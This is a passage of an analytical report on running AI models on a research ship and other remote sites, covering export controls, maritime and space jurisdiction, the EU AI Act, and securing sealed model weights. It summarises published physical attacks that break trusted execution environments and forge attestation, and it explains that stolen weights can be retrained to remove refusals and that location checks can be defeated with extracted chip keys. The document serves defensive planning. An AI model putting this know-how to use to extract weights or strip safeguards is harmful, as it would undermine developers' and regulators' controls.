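The vessel's chips sit idle whenever the hosted model is working, and the institute might want to let partners use them over the satellite link. Until recently, that would have raised few export questions. BIS had published advice that providing computing capacity wasn't subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology.

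The November rule largely abandons that position for advanced AI chips. Suppliers need a licence to provide them to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that the centre will give D:5 or Macau companies access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" (TPP), BIS's measure of computing power. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability of such access. A data centre's refusal to identify its customers is a warning sign that the supplier has to resolve before shipping.

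TechCrunch estimates that the threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, at 16,000 TPP each. The vessel's 16 chips total 256,000 TPP, about 2% of the threshold. Armada's Orion container holds up to 2,880 GPUs, which would total almost four times the threshold even if they were no faster than H200s. BIS also adds together "linked data centers" that share workloads. One Panthalassa vessel with eight or nine GPUs is far below the threshold, but about 90 of them working as a single system could exceed it if they sold enough of their capacity to D:5 companies.

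A small site can still fall under an older rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS already requires a licence when an exporter supplies chips on behalf of a company covered by the restrictions, including one that will use more than half of a data centre's computing remotely. If a Chinese company charters the vessel and reserves most of its computing before the chips leave the US, the 2% figure may not help. Suppliers may also set their own limits. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* cites a CNBC report that Nvidia won't sell to customers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies.

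The duties also continue after delivery. BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as an in-country transfer, so whoever holds the hardware may need a licence even if it hasn't moved and they had no part in importing it. Data centres that were already providing the restricted access have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue.

This part of the rule may not survive in its present form. BIS issued it as an interim rule with a 60-day comment period, and WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the statutory authority for all of it. BIS had previously backed the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS license and penalise remote access in the same way as exports. The House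 of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by 17 November. If it hasn't passed both chambers when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to start again. An operator signing a five-year charter would be unwise to rely on a court either striking the rule down or leaving it in place.

### Whether moving the weights is an export

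The US briefly had an export control written specifically for model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Exporters would have needed a licence to send these weights to any country. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) reports that when BIS issued the rule, it believed no existing model met the definition.

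The category had an unusual exemption for any closed model trained with less computing than the most heavily trained open model, so the threshold for control would have risen automatically as open models were trained with more computing. The reasoning is similar to the argument against sealing a model that free ones have overtaken, although the exemption was based on the computing used in training rather than on what the model could do.

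In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), so the rule's control on AI model weights never operated. The November 2026 rule then formally deleted that control, ECCN 4E091. No US export category now covers AI weights as such.

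The EAR generally don't apply to published technology and software, so the institute can carry the vessel's open model, whose weights anyone may download. A closed model needs more care, because embargoes, lists of prohibited recipients and bans on support for weapons programmes can apply even to items that have no export-control category of their own. The Commerce Department can also restrict a single model by letter, as it did with Fable 5 in June 2026.

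That letter covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Export controls can apply there because the EAR have long recognized the *deemed export*: releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the US counts as an export to that person's country. An equivalent rule covers releases abroad to people from third countries. The rule concerns access to the technology, so a Brazilian scientist who runs a program on a chip doesn't receive an export of the chip. Because the EAR have no category for weights, a crew of mixed nationalities creates no general licensing problem today. Another letter would create one, and the institute would then have hours to work out who aboard could open the files. A list of administrators and their nationalities would help with this and takes very little effort to keep.

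The rules on encrypted transfers may matter more for sealed deployments if export controls on model weights return. Under the EAR, sending unclassified technology abroad is not an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it and nobody intends to store it in an arms-embargoed country or Russia. But knowingly supplying a key that would release controlled technology needs the same authorisation as supplying the technology itself. A developer could therefore load an encrypted model onto a ship in Southampton without this counting as an export, then export the model three weeks later by sending the key over satellite. The developer would have to do the licence check when it released the key, and would need to know where the ship was.

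Other countries have their own controls. European Union law on dual-use goods counts the electronic transmission of controlled software or technology out of the EU as an export. A British institute has to check British law first, and getting clearance from the UK government doesn't remove the need for US clearance.

### Who has jurisdiction at sea

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives coastal states less power the further a ship is from land. The US never joined the convention, but it accepts most of these rules as customary law.

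| Where the vessel is | Who has jurisdiction | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| In port | The port state in full, with the flag state | Customs treatment of the servers; permission for the terminal; compliance with local law |
| Territorial sea, up to 12 nautical miles | The coastal state, though foreign ships may pass through peacefully | Permission for any research; permission for the terminal |
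| Exclusive economic zone, up to 200 nautical miles | The coastal state over resources, research and installations; the flag state over most other matters | Consent for research, with details submitted at least six months ahead |
| High seas | Almost exclusively the flag state | Compliance with British law |

Research is the vessel's biggest legal difficulty. A ship loses its right of innocent passage if it carries out research or survey work in a foreign territorial sea, so the scientists have to stop collecting data there unless they have the coastal state's consent. In the exclusive economic zone, the coastal state can also ask for access to the data and samples. If the model aboard discards most of the images and keeps only the interesting ones, the institute may have trouble meeting such a request. It should agree with the coastal state beforehand on which raw recordings to keep.

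On the high seas, a foreign warship can normally board a British ship only with Britain's consent or on narrow grounds such as suspected piracy or lack of nationality. Running a dangerous model isn't one of those grounds. Britain keeps its authority over the ship there, and British criminal law applies aboard.

An uncrewed floating platform is harder to classify. The convention uses "ship" and "vessel" without defining either. It requires the flag state to ensure that each ship has a properly qualified master and officers, which isn't possible in the usual way when nobody is aboard. Perhaps a controller ashore can act as master. The International Maritime Organization has worked for years on a code for autonomous ships, but mainly for cargo ships, which have little in common with a drifting data centre that generates its own electricity.

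Classification matters most within 200 miles of a coast. If Panthalassa's Ocean 3 is a ship, it has extensive freedom of navigation there and is mainly under its flag state's jurisdiction. If it is an installation used for economic purposes, the coastal state has exclusive jurisdiction over it. Panthalassa could argue that Ocean 3 is a ship because it steers itself and has no anchor or tether. The coastal state would have a strong reply, since the convention expressly gives it sovereign rights over producing energy from water, currents and winds in its zone, and Ocean 3 gets its power from waves. A company in this position would do best to get the coastal state's permission, whichever label it prefers.

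Beyond 200 miles, the platform still needs a flag state. A ship without nationality has no flag state to protect it, and any state's warships may board it. Registration therefore benefits the operator, and it also gives everyone else a government to complain to.

### Who has jurisdiction in orbit

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states internationally responsible for their companies' activities in space and requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of those activities. Under Article VIII, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it while it is in space. If a British company rents computing on a satellite in the US registry, the hardware running its model is under American jurisdiction, even when the satellite is over Britain.

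Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty doesn't specify what a state must supervise, and the US divides supervision among agencies with narrow responsibilities. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and reviews private payloads for risks to public safety, national security and foreign policy. The Federal Communications Commission licenses radio use. Neither licence authorizes an operator to run a particular AI model.

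The FCC's approval of SpaceX's Starmind system illustrates this division. SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026 for up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres, and the FCC opened the application to comment in a public notice (FCC, 2026). It approved most of the application on 25 November in order DA 26-1273. According to Trading Center's *SpaceX, via libera FCC a 1 milione di satelliti per data center* (2026), the order's second page sets out the grant's scope as radio links for backup and emergency telemetry, tracking and command, which operators use to monitor and steer a satellite. Starmind's ordinary traffic will travel by laser between satellites and through SpaceX's Starlink network.

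Báo Mới's *Mỹ cấp phép SpaceX Starmind triển khai một triệu trung tâm* (2026) lists the conditions of SpaceX's US licence for Starmind. SpaceX must stop transmitting if it receives documented evidence of interference, and not resume until it has fixed the cause. It needs a ground-station licence before connecting Starmind to any gateway. Every six months it must report close approaches, failed satellites, re-entries, the number of satellites deployed and how many used the backup radio band. Before launching any satellite to an orbit above 600 km, it must file a complete plan for limiting debris.

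The order therefore gives the FCC useful information about hardware. Neither account reports any condition on which AI models the satellites run, who may use them or what records of use SpaceX keeps. The absence of such a condition would fit how the FCC handled other objections. Báo Mới reports that the FCC declined to consider arguments about heat, economics and a possible space race because they fell outside its authority over radio. Anyone planning to rely on the absence of an AI condition should still read the order itself.

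A million satellites is also the maximum. SpaceX must have one satellite working by 25 November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full number by 2040, and it loses the authorisation if it misses a milestone. It expects to begin deployment as early as 2028, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*. Mathur reported in *Data centres in space?* that the FCC was still reviewing other companies' proposals for orbital data centres, so later authorisations may carry conditions like Starmind's.

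Export law is looser for a system sent into orbit than for one put on a ship. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, launching a spacecraft or payload into space is not an export. A US company can therefore launch advanced chips on its own satellite from a US site without the licence it would need to send the same chips to Singapore. Shipping the satellite to a foreign launch site is still an export, and transferring it to a foreign owner may be one too.

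### Duties that follow the output into the European Union

The EU's AI Act can apply to a system that never enters the EU, because it covers providers and deployers in other countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". A provider develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses one in its work. The explanatory text refers to output *intended* for use in the EU, which suggests that the Act wouldn't apply just because somebody later forwarded a report to Paris. In the vessel's case, the institute deliberately sends its findings to the Portuguese agency, so it is probably a deployer covered by the Act.

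The Act exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. That exemption probably won't cover a general-purpose model used on a research ship, because the developer built the model for many other purposes.

A deployer covered by the Act often has little to do. Most of a deployer's duties concern *high-risk* systems, which the Act defines by use. They include certain systems for hiring and managing workers, controlling critical infrastructure, law enforcement and border control. Identifying plankton in photographs isn't on the list. If the institute's crewing office in Lisbon used the ship's model to rank applications from sailors, that use would normally be high-risk, even with the same weights on the same chips. The operator should therefore list the model's uses and have someone update the list when the crew find new ones.

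Human oversight would be the hardest high-risk duty to meet at a remote site. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the Act doesn't specify where they must be. A supervisor in Southampton could meet the requirement while the link is up, but couldn't interrupt the system during a two-hour outage. On a crewed ship, it therefore makes sense to train and authorise someone aboard as well. The operator of an uncrewed platform would need to show that the system halts safely by itself or does nothing high-risk while out of contact.

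Keeping records is easier. Deployers of a high-risk system must keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. Six months of the vessel's text output at full rate is about 63 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap drive. Input logs could be much larger if they include images. The developer may hold most of the hosted model's logs, so the contract should give the institute a copy or the right to get one.

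These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. It makes sense to design for them now if the equipment will be at sea in 2028, because adding a logging system or a stop control to a remote machine is much harder than installing one in port.

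Many of the containers that companies are building for armed forces will fall outside the Act, which excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates it. If a navy lends its container to a civilian agency for disaster relief or policing, the exclusion no longer covers that use. An officer approving the loan might not realise that it changes which law applies, so the container's paperwork should include a note about this. Armed forces also remain subject to their own national law and the law of armed conflict.

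### Whether orbit or the high seas put a model beyond the law

Most operators that put a server in orbit or in international waters are still within reach of at least one government, because their directors, bank accounts and customers remain on land. A court can act against all of these even if the server is a thousand miles offshore.

Governments faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when pirate radio stations broadcast to Britain from ships and old sea forts outside its territorial waters. In 1967 Parliament made it an offence for British people to work for the stations, supply them or buy advertising from them, and most of the stations closed. The Law of the Sea Convention later allowed any state that could receive unauthorised broadcasts from the high seas to prosecute the people responsible. That provision wouldn't apply to an AI service that answers individual customers, because such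 a service isn't broadcasting, but it is a precedent for basing jurisdiction on where a signal is received. The EU's AI Act similarly applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if their system's output is used there.

A satellite operator depends on governments more than a ship's operator does. It needs a launch, and the states involved in a launch can be liable for damage the satellite causes, so they have good reason to be selective. It also needs radio spectrum, at least as a backup, and permission for its ground stations. The FCC can revoke SpaceX's authorisation, and SpaceX could hardly ignore a revocation while its Starlink business depends on other FCC licences.

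The claim is partly true, because laws that depend on territory can stop applying. RBC-Ukraine's *SpaceX хоче вивести на орбіту мільйон супутників Starmind*, citing Ars Technica, reports that the FCC carried out no comprehensive environmental assessment of Starmind, partly because it now treats activity in space as outside US territory for that purpose. The November chip rule may have a similar weakness. It covers data centres "anywhere in the world", but it treats a later change of use as a transfer within a country, and the high seas and orbit are not in any country. BIS would presumably argue that the rule still applies, but a company with a lot of money at stake might let a court decide.

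An operator could also choose which governments have jurisdiction over it. A company could base itself and register its satellites in a state with no AI law, launch from a friendly country and sell only to customers outside the EU. That state would have jurisdiction over the company but might not want to exercise it, and Article VIII would make it hard for other governments to interfere with the satellites lawfully. They would have to rely on diplomacy, sanctions and the company's need for chips, most of which are subject to US export law. An operator needs a cooperative government to exploit this gap, and with one it could do the same on land.

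The British vessel has no such option. Britain has jurisdiction over it everywhere, BIS claims jurisdiction over its chips, and the Portuguese agency's involvement brings in EU law. The practical difficulty is that none of these authorities will be aboard. If a technician copies a closed model's weights to a portable drive 600 miles from land, that may breach a contract and several laws, but people ashore may not find out until the ship is back in port.

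## Protecting the weights on hardware that others can touch

Suppose last season's recordings show that the vessel's open model misses too many important images, so the institute asks for a sealed copy of a closed model. The file on the ship's drives is encrypted, so it is fairly easy to stop the technician with a portable drive from taking usable weights. Someone who opens the server is much harder to stop, and today's protected processors weren't designed to resist that kind of physical access.

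### Who might attack the hardware

A thief who boards in port has little time and will probably take drives or whole servers. Unplugging a server wipes the keys from its memory, so encryption is usually enough against this kind of theft.

A force that captures the ship may get the servers while they are running, and can then work on them for months in a laboratory. Besides a hostile navy, the attacker could be a port state, which has full jurisdiction over a visiting ship. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists access compelled by law enforcement or governments among the ways an attacker could reach a server. It also lists tampering during transit or installation, so an attack on the ship could begin in the shipyard.

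An insider has less equipment than a government but knows the ship's routine and may already have the administrator's password. The hardest adversary to defend against is the site holder. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a cloud provider's disloyal employees from end users who attack their own machines to get at somebody else's proprietary data. A dishonest site holder is like the end user, since it owns the server, decides who enters the room and can schedule a shutdown whenever it likes. The institute is probably honest, but the developer has to decide without being able to check that.

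### A sealed deployment, step by step

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that hides code and data from the machine's administrator. Current server versions, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer running on the physical one. Intel's older SGX protects individual programs. A sealed deployment combines a TEE with a *key service*, normally a computer ashore that the developer controls.

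The developer first encrypts the weights, preferably with a different key for each ship, and the operator loads the encrypted file in Southampton. Encryption protects the file in transit and on the drive, but not once a machine has the key. Separate keys add limited protection because every ship in a fleet carries the same model, so anyone who extracts readable weights from one ship has the model used on all of them.

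The server then starts a protected virtual machine from *measured* software. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD does this. A small security processor on the chip computes a digital fingerprint of the virtual machine's initial contents. It also generates a new key for encrypting the virtual machine's memory, which the administrator never receives. If anyone changes the software before launch, the fingerprint changes too. The fingerprint identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe, because the developer's own program could have a bug that lets a user read out the weights. The developer should therefore keep this software small, leave out any administrator login and have outsiders review it.

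The software can be valuable too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a developer's know-how is partly in its source code. The host can normally read the software it starts a virtual machine from, so any secret code should go in the encrypted package with the weights.

The next step is remote attestation, in which the processor signs a report containing the fingerprint, using a key that a chain of certificates links to the chip maker. The GPUs need to produce a report too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which a remote party checks an Intel report together with an Nvidia one, and the GPU releases its session keys only after its certificates pass. Two valid reports are good evidence that genuine chips started known software, but they don't show who has the chips. *Physical integrity, attestation,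 and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, points out that a report from a hosting company's server can be indistinguishable from one produced in an attacker's garage.

The key service therefore needs a list of approved chips as well as a list of approved software. In standard terms, the ship's server is the *attester*, whoever checks its report is the *verifier*, and whoever relies on the result is the *relying party*. The key service is usually both verifier and relying party. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a simple way to build the list of chips. An organisation reads each processor's unique identifier on its own premises and signs a certificate for it. The verifier later compares that identifier with the one in the attestation evidence, which added about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. Intel has a similar scheme, Platform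 Ownership Endorsements, for its own processors. Both schemes cover processors but not GPUs, so the vessel's list would also need the identities of its 16 GPUs.

An approved list also helps with a weakness in the connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which a client verified a legitimate server but encrypted its data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Sakurai argues that checking which organisation manages the chip can reduce the risk.

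The list can't protect the approved machine. Sakurai assumes that attackers can't touch the registered hardware and leaves the organisation to guard it. This works for a bank that registers servers in its own basement. If the site holder is the suspected adversary, its signature is worthless, so the developer, or an integrator the developer trusts, should register the chips before delivery.

If every check passes, the key service encrypts the weights' key so that only the attested virtual machine can read it, and sends it over the satellite link. The service can add other conditions, such as the ship's location or an expiry date. Key release shows only that the machine passed the checks at that moment. The developer can refuse the next request but can't take back a key the server already holds.

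Finally, the virtual machine decrypts the weights and loads them into the GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance* reports that confidential computing on Nvidia's Blackwell chips protects GPU memory and encrypts the link from the processor and the links between GPUs. The vessel's H200s are from the previous generation. Each has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a 1 TB model needs at least eight of them, which constantly pass intermediate results to each other. Before buying, the operator should ask Nvidia which of these links the H200's multi-GPU mode leaves unencrypted.

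"Protected" memory here mainly means memory that other software can't read. *CloakLM* (2026) notes that the weights stay in GPU memory while the model is in service and that the GPU reads them in a predictable order, which makes them an unusually stable target for someone with instruments attached to the hardware. *Tessera* (2026) proposes a chip design that keeps the weights encrypted in main memory and decrypts them only inside the processor, but the design is for small edge devices, and the vessel's operator can't add it to an H200.

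### What changes when the link drops out

The server loses its keys when it loses power. The developer wants this if the server is stolen, but it also means that after a generator fault, the model can't restart until the link is up and the key service has checked the machine again and released the keys.

On the vessel, restarts are more likely to coincide with link outages than chance would predict, since a power failure can take down the satellite terminal and the servers together. After the link returns and the key arrives, reloading 1 TB of weights from drives that read 5 gigabytes a second takes another 200 seconds. The wait is tolerable because the vessel can run an open model in the meantime.

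A site that is out of contact for weeks may not be able to wait for a connection before restarting its model. One solution is to *cache* the key on the server's own drive, encrypted so that only the same processor running the same software can recover it. The server can then restart the model without contacting anyone, even if it has been stolen. A developer that wants to withhold permission has to wait for the cached key to expire.

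The alternative is a local verifier, a separate device on board that holds the key and does the checks. All the operations in Sakurai's system took less than 10 milliseconds, so the computation is easy, but protecting the verifier is hard. If the site holder can open it and change its rules, an attacker can attack the verifier instead of the server.

A local verifier may also work from out-of-date information. Sakurai's design lets an organisation publish a revocation list of chips it no longer trusts, but a verifier that is out of contact can't receive new revocations. Firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware, causes the same problem. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a flaw that ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026. The flaw let a malicious host read protected memory on AMD servers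 and forge attestation reports without touching the hardware. AMD issued firmware updates, but a ship that sailed in March would have missed them. A verifier aboard would have kept approving the vulnerable version, while a key service ashore could have started rejecting it the same day.

The site holder could also block new revocation lists, so the verifier should refuse to release a key if its list is too old. The verifier needs a clock that the site holder can't set back. Seven days would be a sensible limit for the vessel, since its short outages would almost never trigger it. Checking the list should also be compulsory, whereas in TEE Anchor it is optional.

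### What physical attacks have defeated

For years, physical attacks seemed too expensive for most people. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that put the price of the equipment at about $170,000. Four attacks published since September 2025 cost far less. In the table, Battering RAM's price comes from KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the attack. The details of WireTap and the time for TEE.fail come from the Ritual engineer's post.

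| Attack | Published | What the researchers defeated | Reported cost and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Intel SGX on older servers, including attestation reports that passed Intel's check | Under $1,000; under 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Intel and AMD protections on older servers, exposing protected data | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP on current servers, plus reliance on Nvidia's GPU attestation | Under $1,000; about 15 minutes |
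| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel TDX, including its attestation; more limited effects on AMD SEV-SNP | $159 in parts; installation in minutes |

All four require somebody to get inside the server. The $159 figure for DDRop also excludes the researchers' development work and the labour of assembly. But the team has published its design files and firmware, so anyone repeating the work needs less skill than the team did.

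The Nvidia result matters most for model weights. Chuang and colleagues passed off one computer's GPU attestation as another's, then ran workloads without any protection while still passing the check. A key service that relied on that check alone could have sent its key to an unprotected machine.

None of these publications reports copying a large model out of GPU memory. An attacker who can forge attestation may not need to, because the key service would release the key and the encrypted file is already on the ship's drive. A list of approved chips would block forged reports from unknown chips, but it is much weaker if the attacker has extracted the signing key of a chip on the list. After one short visit, the attacker could then keep obtaining keys until somebody noticed and revoked the chip.

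Intel and AMD consider these physical attacks out of scope for their protections. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change the company's earlier position on this. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because such attacks are out of scope. Both companies gave much the same answer about DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

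The makers have a fair point. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) notes that the threat models for this technology have always excluded physical attacks, and Asad and colleagues think the new results confirm that this limit was set in the right place. The makers also gave up some protection to get more capacity. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's earlier design for personal computers had stronger memory encryption but supported only 512 MB of protected memory, while the server design supports 1 TB. The earlier design would have been useless for a model as large as the vessel's.

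The exclusion can change. After an earlier attack called BadRAM, AMD added a start-up check that attestation now reports. But Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it can't repair the memory encryption in existing processors with an update, so a server bought today will probably have this weakness for its whole service life. Designs that build on these chips tend to inherit the exclusion. *PAL\*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting the properties of generative models, puts both memory attacks and the physical swapping of GPUs out of scope.

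### Why the exclusion matters more on a ship

Asad and colleagues describe an odd division of trust, in which the hardware is designed to resist attacks by the company running the server's software, but its security depends on the same company not physically attacking the chips. This can be reasonable in a large data centre. The Ritual engineer describes Google's armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical access control. An attacker there would probably need several accomplices, any of whom might reveal the plan.

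On the vessel, the technician who knows the administrator's password may also have the only key to the computer room. An average outage lasts two hours, eight times as long as the 15 minutes that the Ritual engineer gives for TEE.fail. The technician could also shut the servers down for "maintenance" without arousing much suspicion ashore, and the rest of the crew are unlikely to recognise an unfamiliar part inside one. An attacker who needs more time may have weeks before the vessel reaches its next port.

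Other remote sites carry different risks. A container on a guarded military base has much of the protection of a data centre unless an enemy overruns the base. Panthalassa's floating platforms have no crew, which removes the risk of a crew member becoming an insider threat but leaves nobody on board to notice a boat alongside. A satellite is extremely hard to touch after launch, so most of the risk is at the factory and the launch site.

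### Enclosures that respond to tampering

Banks and governments have long stored valuable keys in devices that erase them when somebody breaks in. The main certification is FIPS 140-3, a US and Canadian standard with four levels. Level 1 requires only production-grade components. At Level 2, the device must show evidence of tampering, such as a broken seal. A Level 3 device must erase its unprotected keys when someone opens its cover or door. Level 4 requires an envelope that detects penetration from any direction, as well as protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages.

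A FIPS certificate covers only the *cryptographic module* it names, typically a card or small box called a hardware security module. The module is a good choice for a local verifier, but it doesn't protect the GPU rack next to it. Once the module releases the key, the weights are only as safe as the server. A salesperson who describes a container as "FIPS certified" may mean only one card inside it, so the buyer should ask for the certificate and check what the boundary includes.

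An integrator could build a tamper-responsive enclosure around the whole rack, with sensors on every panel and a battery to keep them working if the power is cut. The enclosure would need its own evaluation and would be awkward to operate. Sixteen H200s can draw about 11 kilowatts, so it needs openings for air or coolant. A ship's vibration could set off the sensors, and somebody would have to disarm them to replace a failed fan.

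False alarms needn't be disastrous, though. The weights on the drive are already encrypted, so the enclosure only has to erase a small key and clear the memory of the processors and GPUs. The developer can send a new key by satellite, but should wait until somebody has inspected the rack. If it doesn't trust anyone on board to do that, the ship will have to use its open model until the next port. Without a link or a fallback model, a false alarm could end the mission.

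### How secure the vessel could be on RAND's scale

The most widely used security scale for model weights comes from a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. Its five security levels (SL1 to SL5) correspond to increasingly capable attackers. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes SL1, SL3 and SL5 in similar terms to the table below. The table's last column is a rough judgement about the example vessel, not a formal assessment.

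| Level | Attackers it should withstand | What it would take on the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted drives and a locked room |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Key release to approved chips, current firmware and a well-secured network |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Guards or strict two-person access, plus a tamper-responsive rack |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Probably out of reach on a civilian ship |
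| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Out of reach |

Moving from SL2 to SL3 is the difficult step, because an insider on a ship can touch the hardware. The highest level, SL5, offers little guidance for a ship, because *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn that level into requirements, focuses on AI data centres.

A model's weights are also only as secure as the least protected site that holds a copy. If a developer protects a model at SL3 in its data centres but puts a copy on a ship at SL2, a thief would do better to target the ship. A safety framework that requires SL3 for a model therefore requires it on the ship too, and the institute should ask whether such a requirement applies before paying for special hardware.

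### What a thief could do with the copy

A stolen model may be more dangerous than the one the developer released. A thief can run it without the classifiers that screen requests. Removing the model's trained refusals takes more work, but a thief who can read the weights can train the model further to change its behaviour. This costs very little compared with the original training, and researchers have repeatedly removed refusals from open models this way.

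Anyone judging how much harm a stolen copy could do should therefore look at test results for the model without its safeguards. A model whose public version refuses every dangerous request could still belong in the High row of the rule for deciding where weights may go.

Retraining is also a risk for a sealed copy that nobody has stolen. The scientists might reasonably want to adapt the model to their plankton images, and many systems do this by loading a small file of extra weights. The approved software should accept only files that the developer has signed, because otherwise a user could load one that weakens the model's refusals. The weights of the open model on board aren't secret, but the crew should still check the file's fingerprint against the published one in case somebody has replaced the file.

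### What the vessel should use

The hosted model with an open fallback is still the safest arrangement, because it puts no secret weights on the ship. The developer should supply a sealed copy only if the institute has shown that it needs one and the ship can meet the level of security that the developer's own framework requires. For a High model, the ship would probably need at least a guard or two-person access to the computer room.

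The key service should stay ashore, with no cached key or local verifier on the ship, because the ship's outages are too short to justify either. In Southampton, before the ship sails, the developer or its integrator should record the identities of the processors and GPUs, inspect the servers and put numbered seals on them. A door sensor and camera can send their records ashore over the satellite link. If the servers restart after an unexplained shutdown, particularly one that coincided with an outage, the developer should withhold the key until it has reviewed those records.

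Port calls need special care because strangers come aboard and the port state can demand access. The crew should shut down the sealed model before arriving in Singapore and ask for a new key only after leaving and checking the seals. The scientists would have to use the open model for those few days. This protects the weights while the ship is in port, but a part that someone hid in a server there could still expose them later, so someone must inspect the machines before the key arrives.

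These measures would stop an ordinary thief and make an insider's work slower and easier to notice. They wouldn't reliably stop a skilled insider with a long voyage ahead, or a government that seized the ship while the model was running. They also wouldn't stop an authorised user from training an imitation on the model's answers, which at full speed amount to 86.4 million tokens a day.

If the developer thinks its model is too far ahead of open models to risk theft, it should refuse to supply the sealed copy. The institute would then have to bring the images that its open model can't handle back to port on drives and run them through the hosted model there.

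## Checking where the system is

A developer that supplies a sealed copy may want its key service to withhold the key when the ship is somewhere it shouldn't be. The institute also has to keep track of its chips, because bringing an H200 ashore in some countries can require an export licence. Both need to check the ship's location from shore, but most available methods locate only one part of the system.

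### Chips, terminal and weights

A system's location can mean the location of its chips, its satellite terminal or its weights. All three are normally aboard the ship, but they can be separated, so locating one does not establish where the others are. If a thief carried a server ashore in Lisbon and left the terminal on the mast, the terminal would still show the ship on its planned route.

Separating the weights from the chips is even easier. If somebody runs a stolen copy in a warehouse, the 16 chips in the computer room will still pass every location check, and none of the methods below can detect the copy. Locating the chips helps locate the weights only in a sealed deployment whose hardware protection still works. For the open model on board, only the chips' location matters.

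### Timing a signed reply

A *delay-based location check* limits how far away a chip can be, using the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It needs a *landmark server*, a trusted computer at a known place, and works as follows:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into it, as in remote attestation, and sends it back.
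3. The server stops the timer and checks that the signature belongs to the right chip.
4. The server subtracts the shortest time in which the chip could have produced the signature. The signal can't have spent longer than the remainder travelling.

The chip's distance from the server is then at most

distance ≤ speed of light × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2.

The division by two is there because the signal travels out and back. Light covers about 300,000 km a second, so each millisecond (ms) of travel time allows for 150 km of distance. If 2 ms remain after subtracting the processing time, the chip is within

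300,000 km/s × 0.002 s ÷ 2 = 300 km.

If 40 ms remain, which is typical of a path through a low-orbit satellite, the limit is

300,000 km/s × 0.040 s ÷ 2 = 6,000 km.

Delays can make a chip look further away but never nearer. Routing location pings through a proxy near the landmark server doesn't defeat this check, because the proxy would still have to fetch the signature from the distant chip, which takes time. To make the chip look nearer, a thief would need to extract its signing key and use it on a machine close to the server. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objected that people could use proxy networks, which is a good objection to guessing a chip's location from its internet address.

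The processing time is a weaker point. If the server subtracts 5 ms for signing but a thief gets the signature in 1 ms, the chip could be 600 km beyond the calculated limit. Subtracting less time reduces this risk but enlarges the circle in which the chip could be.

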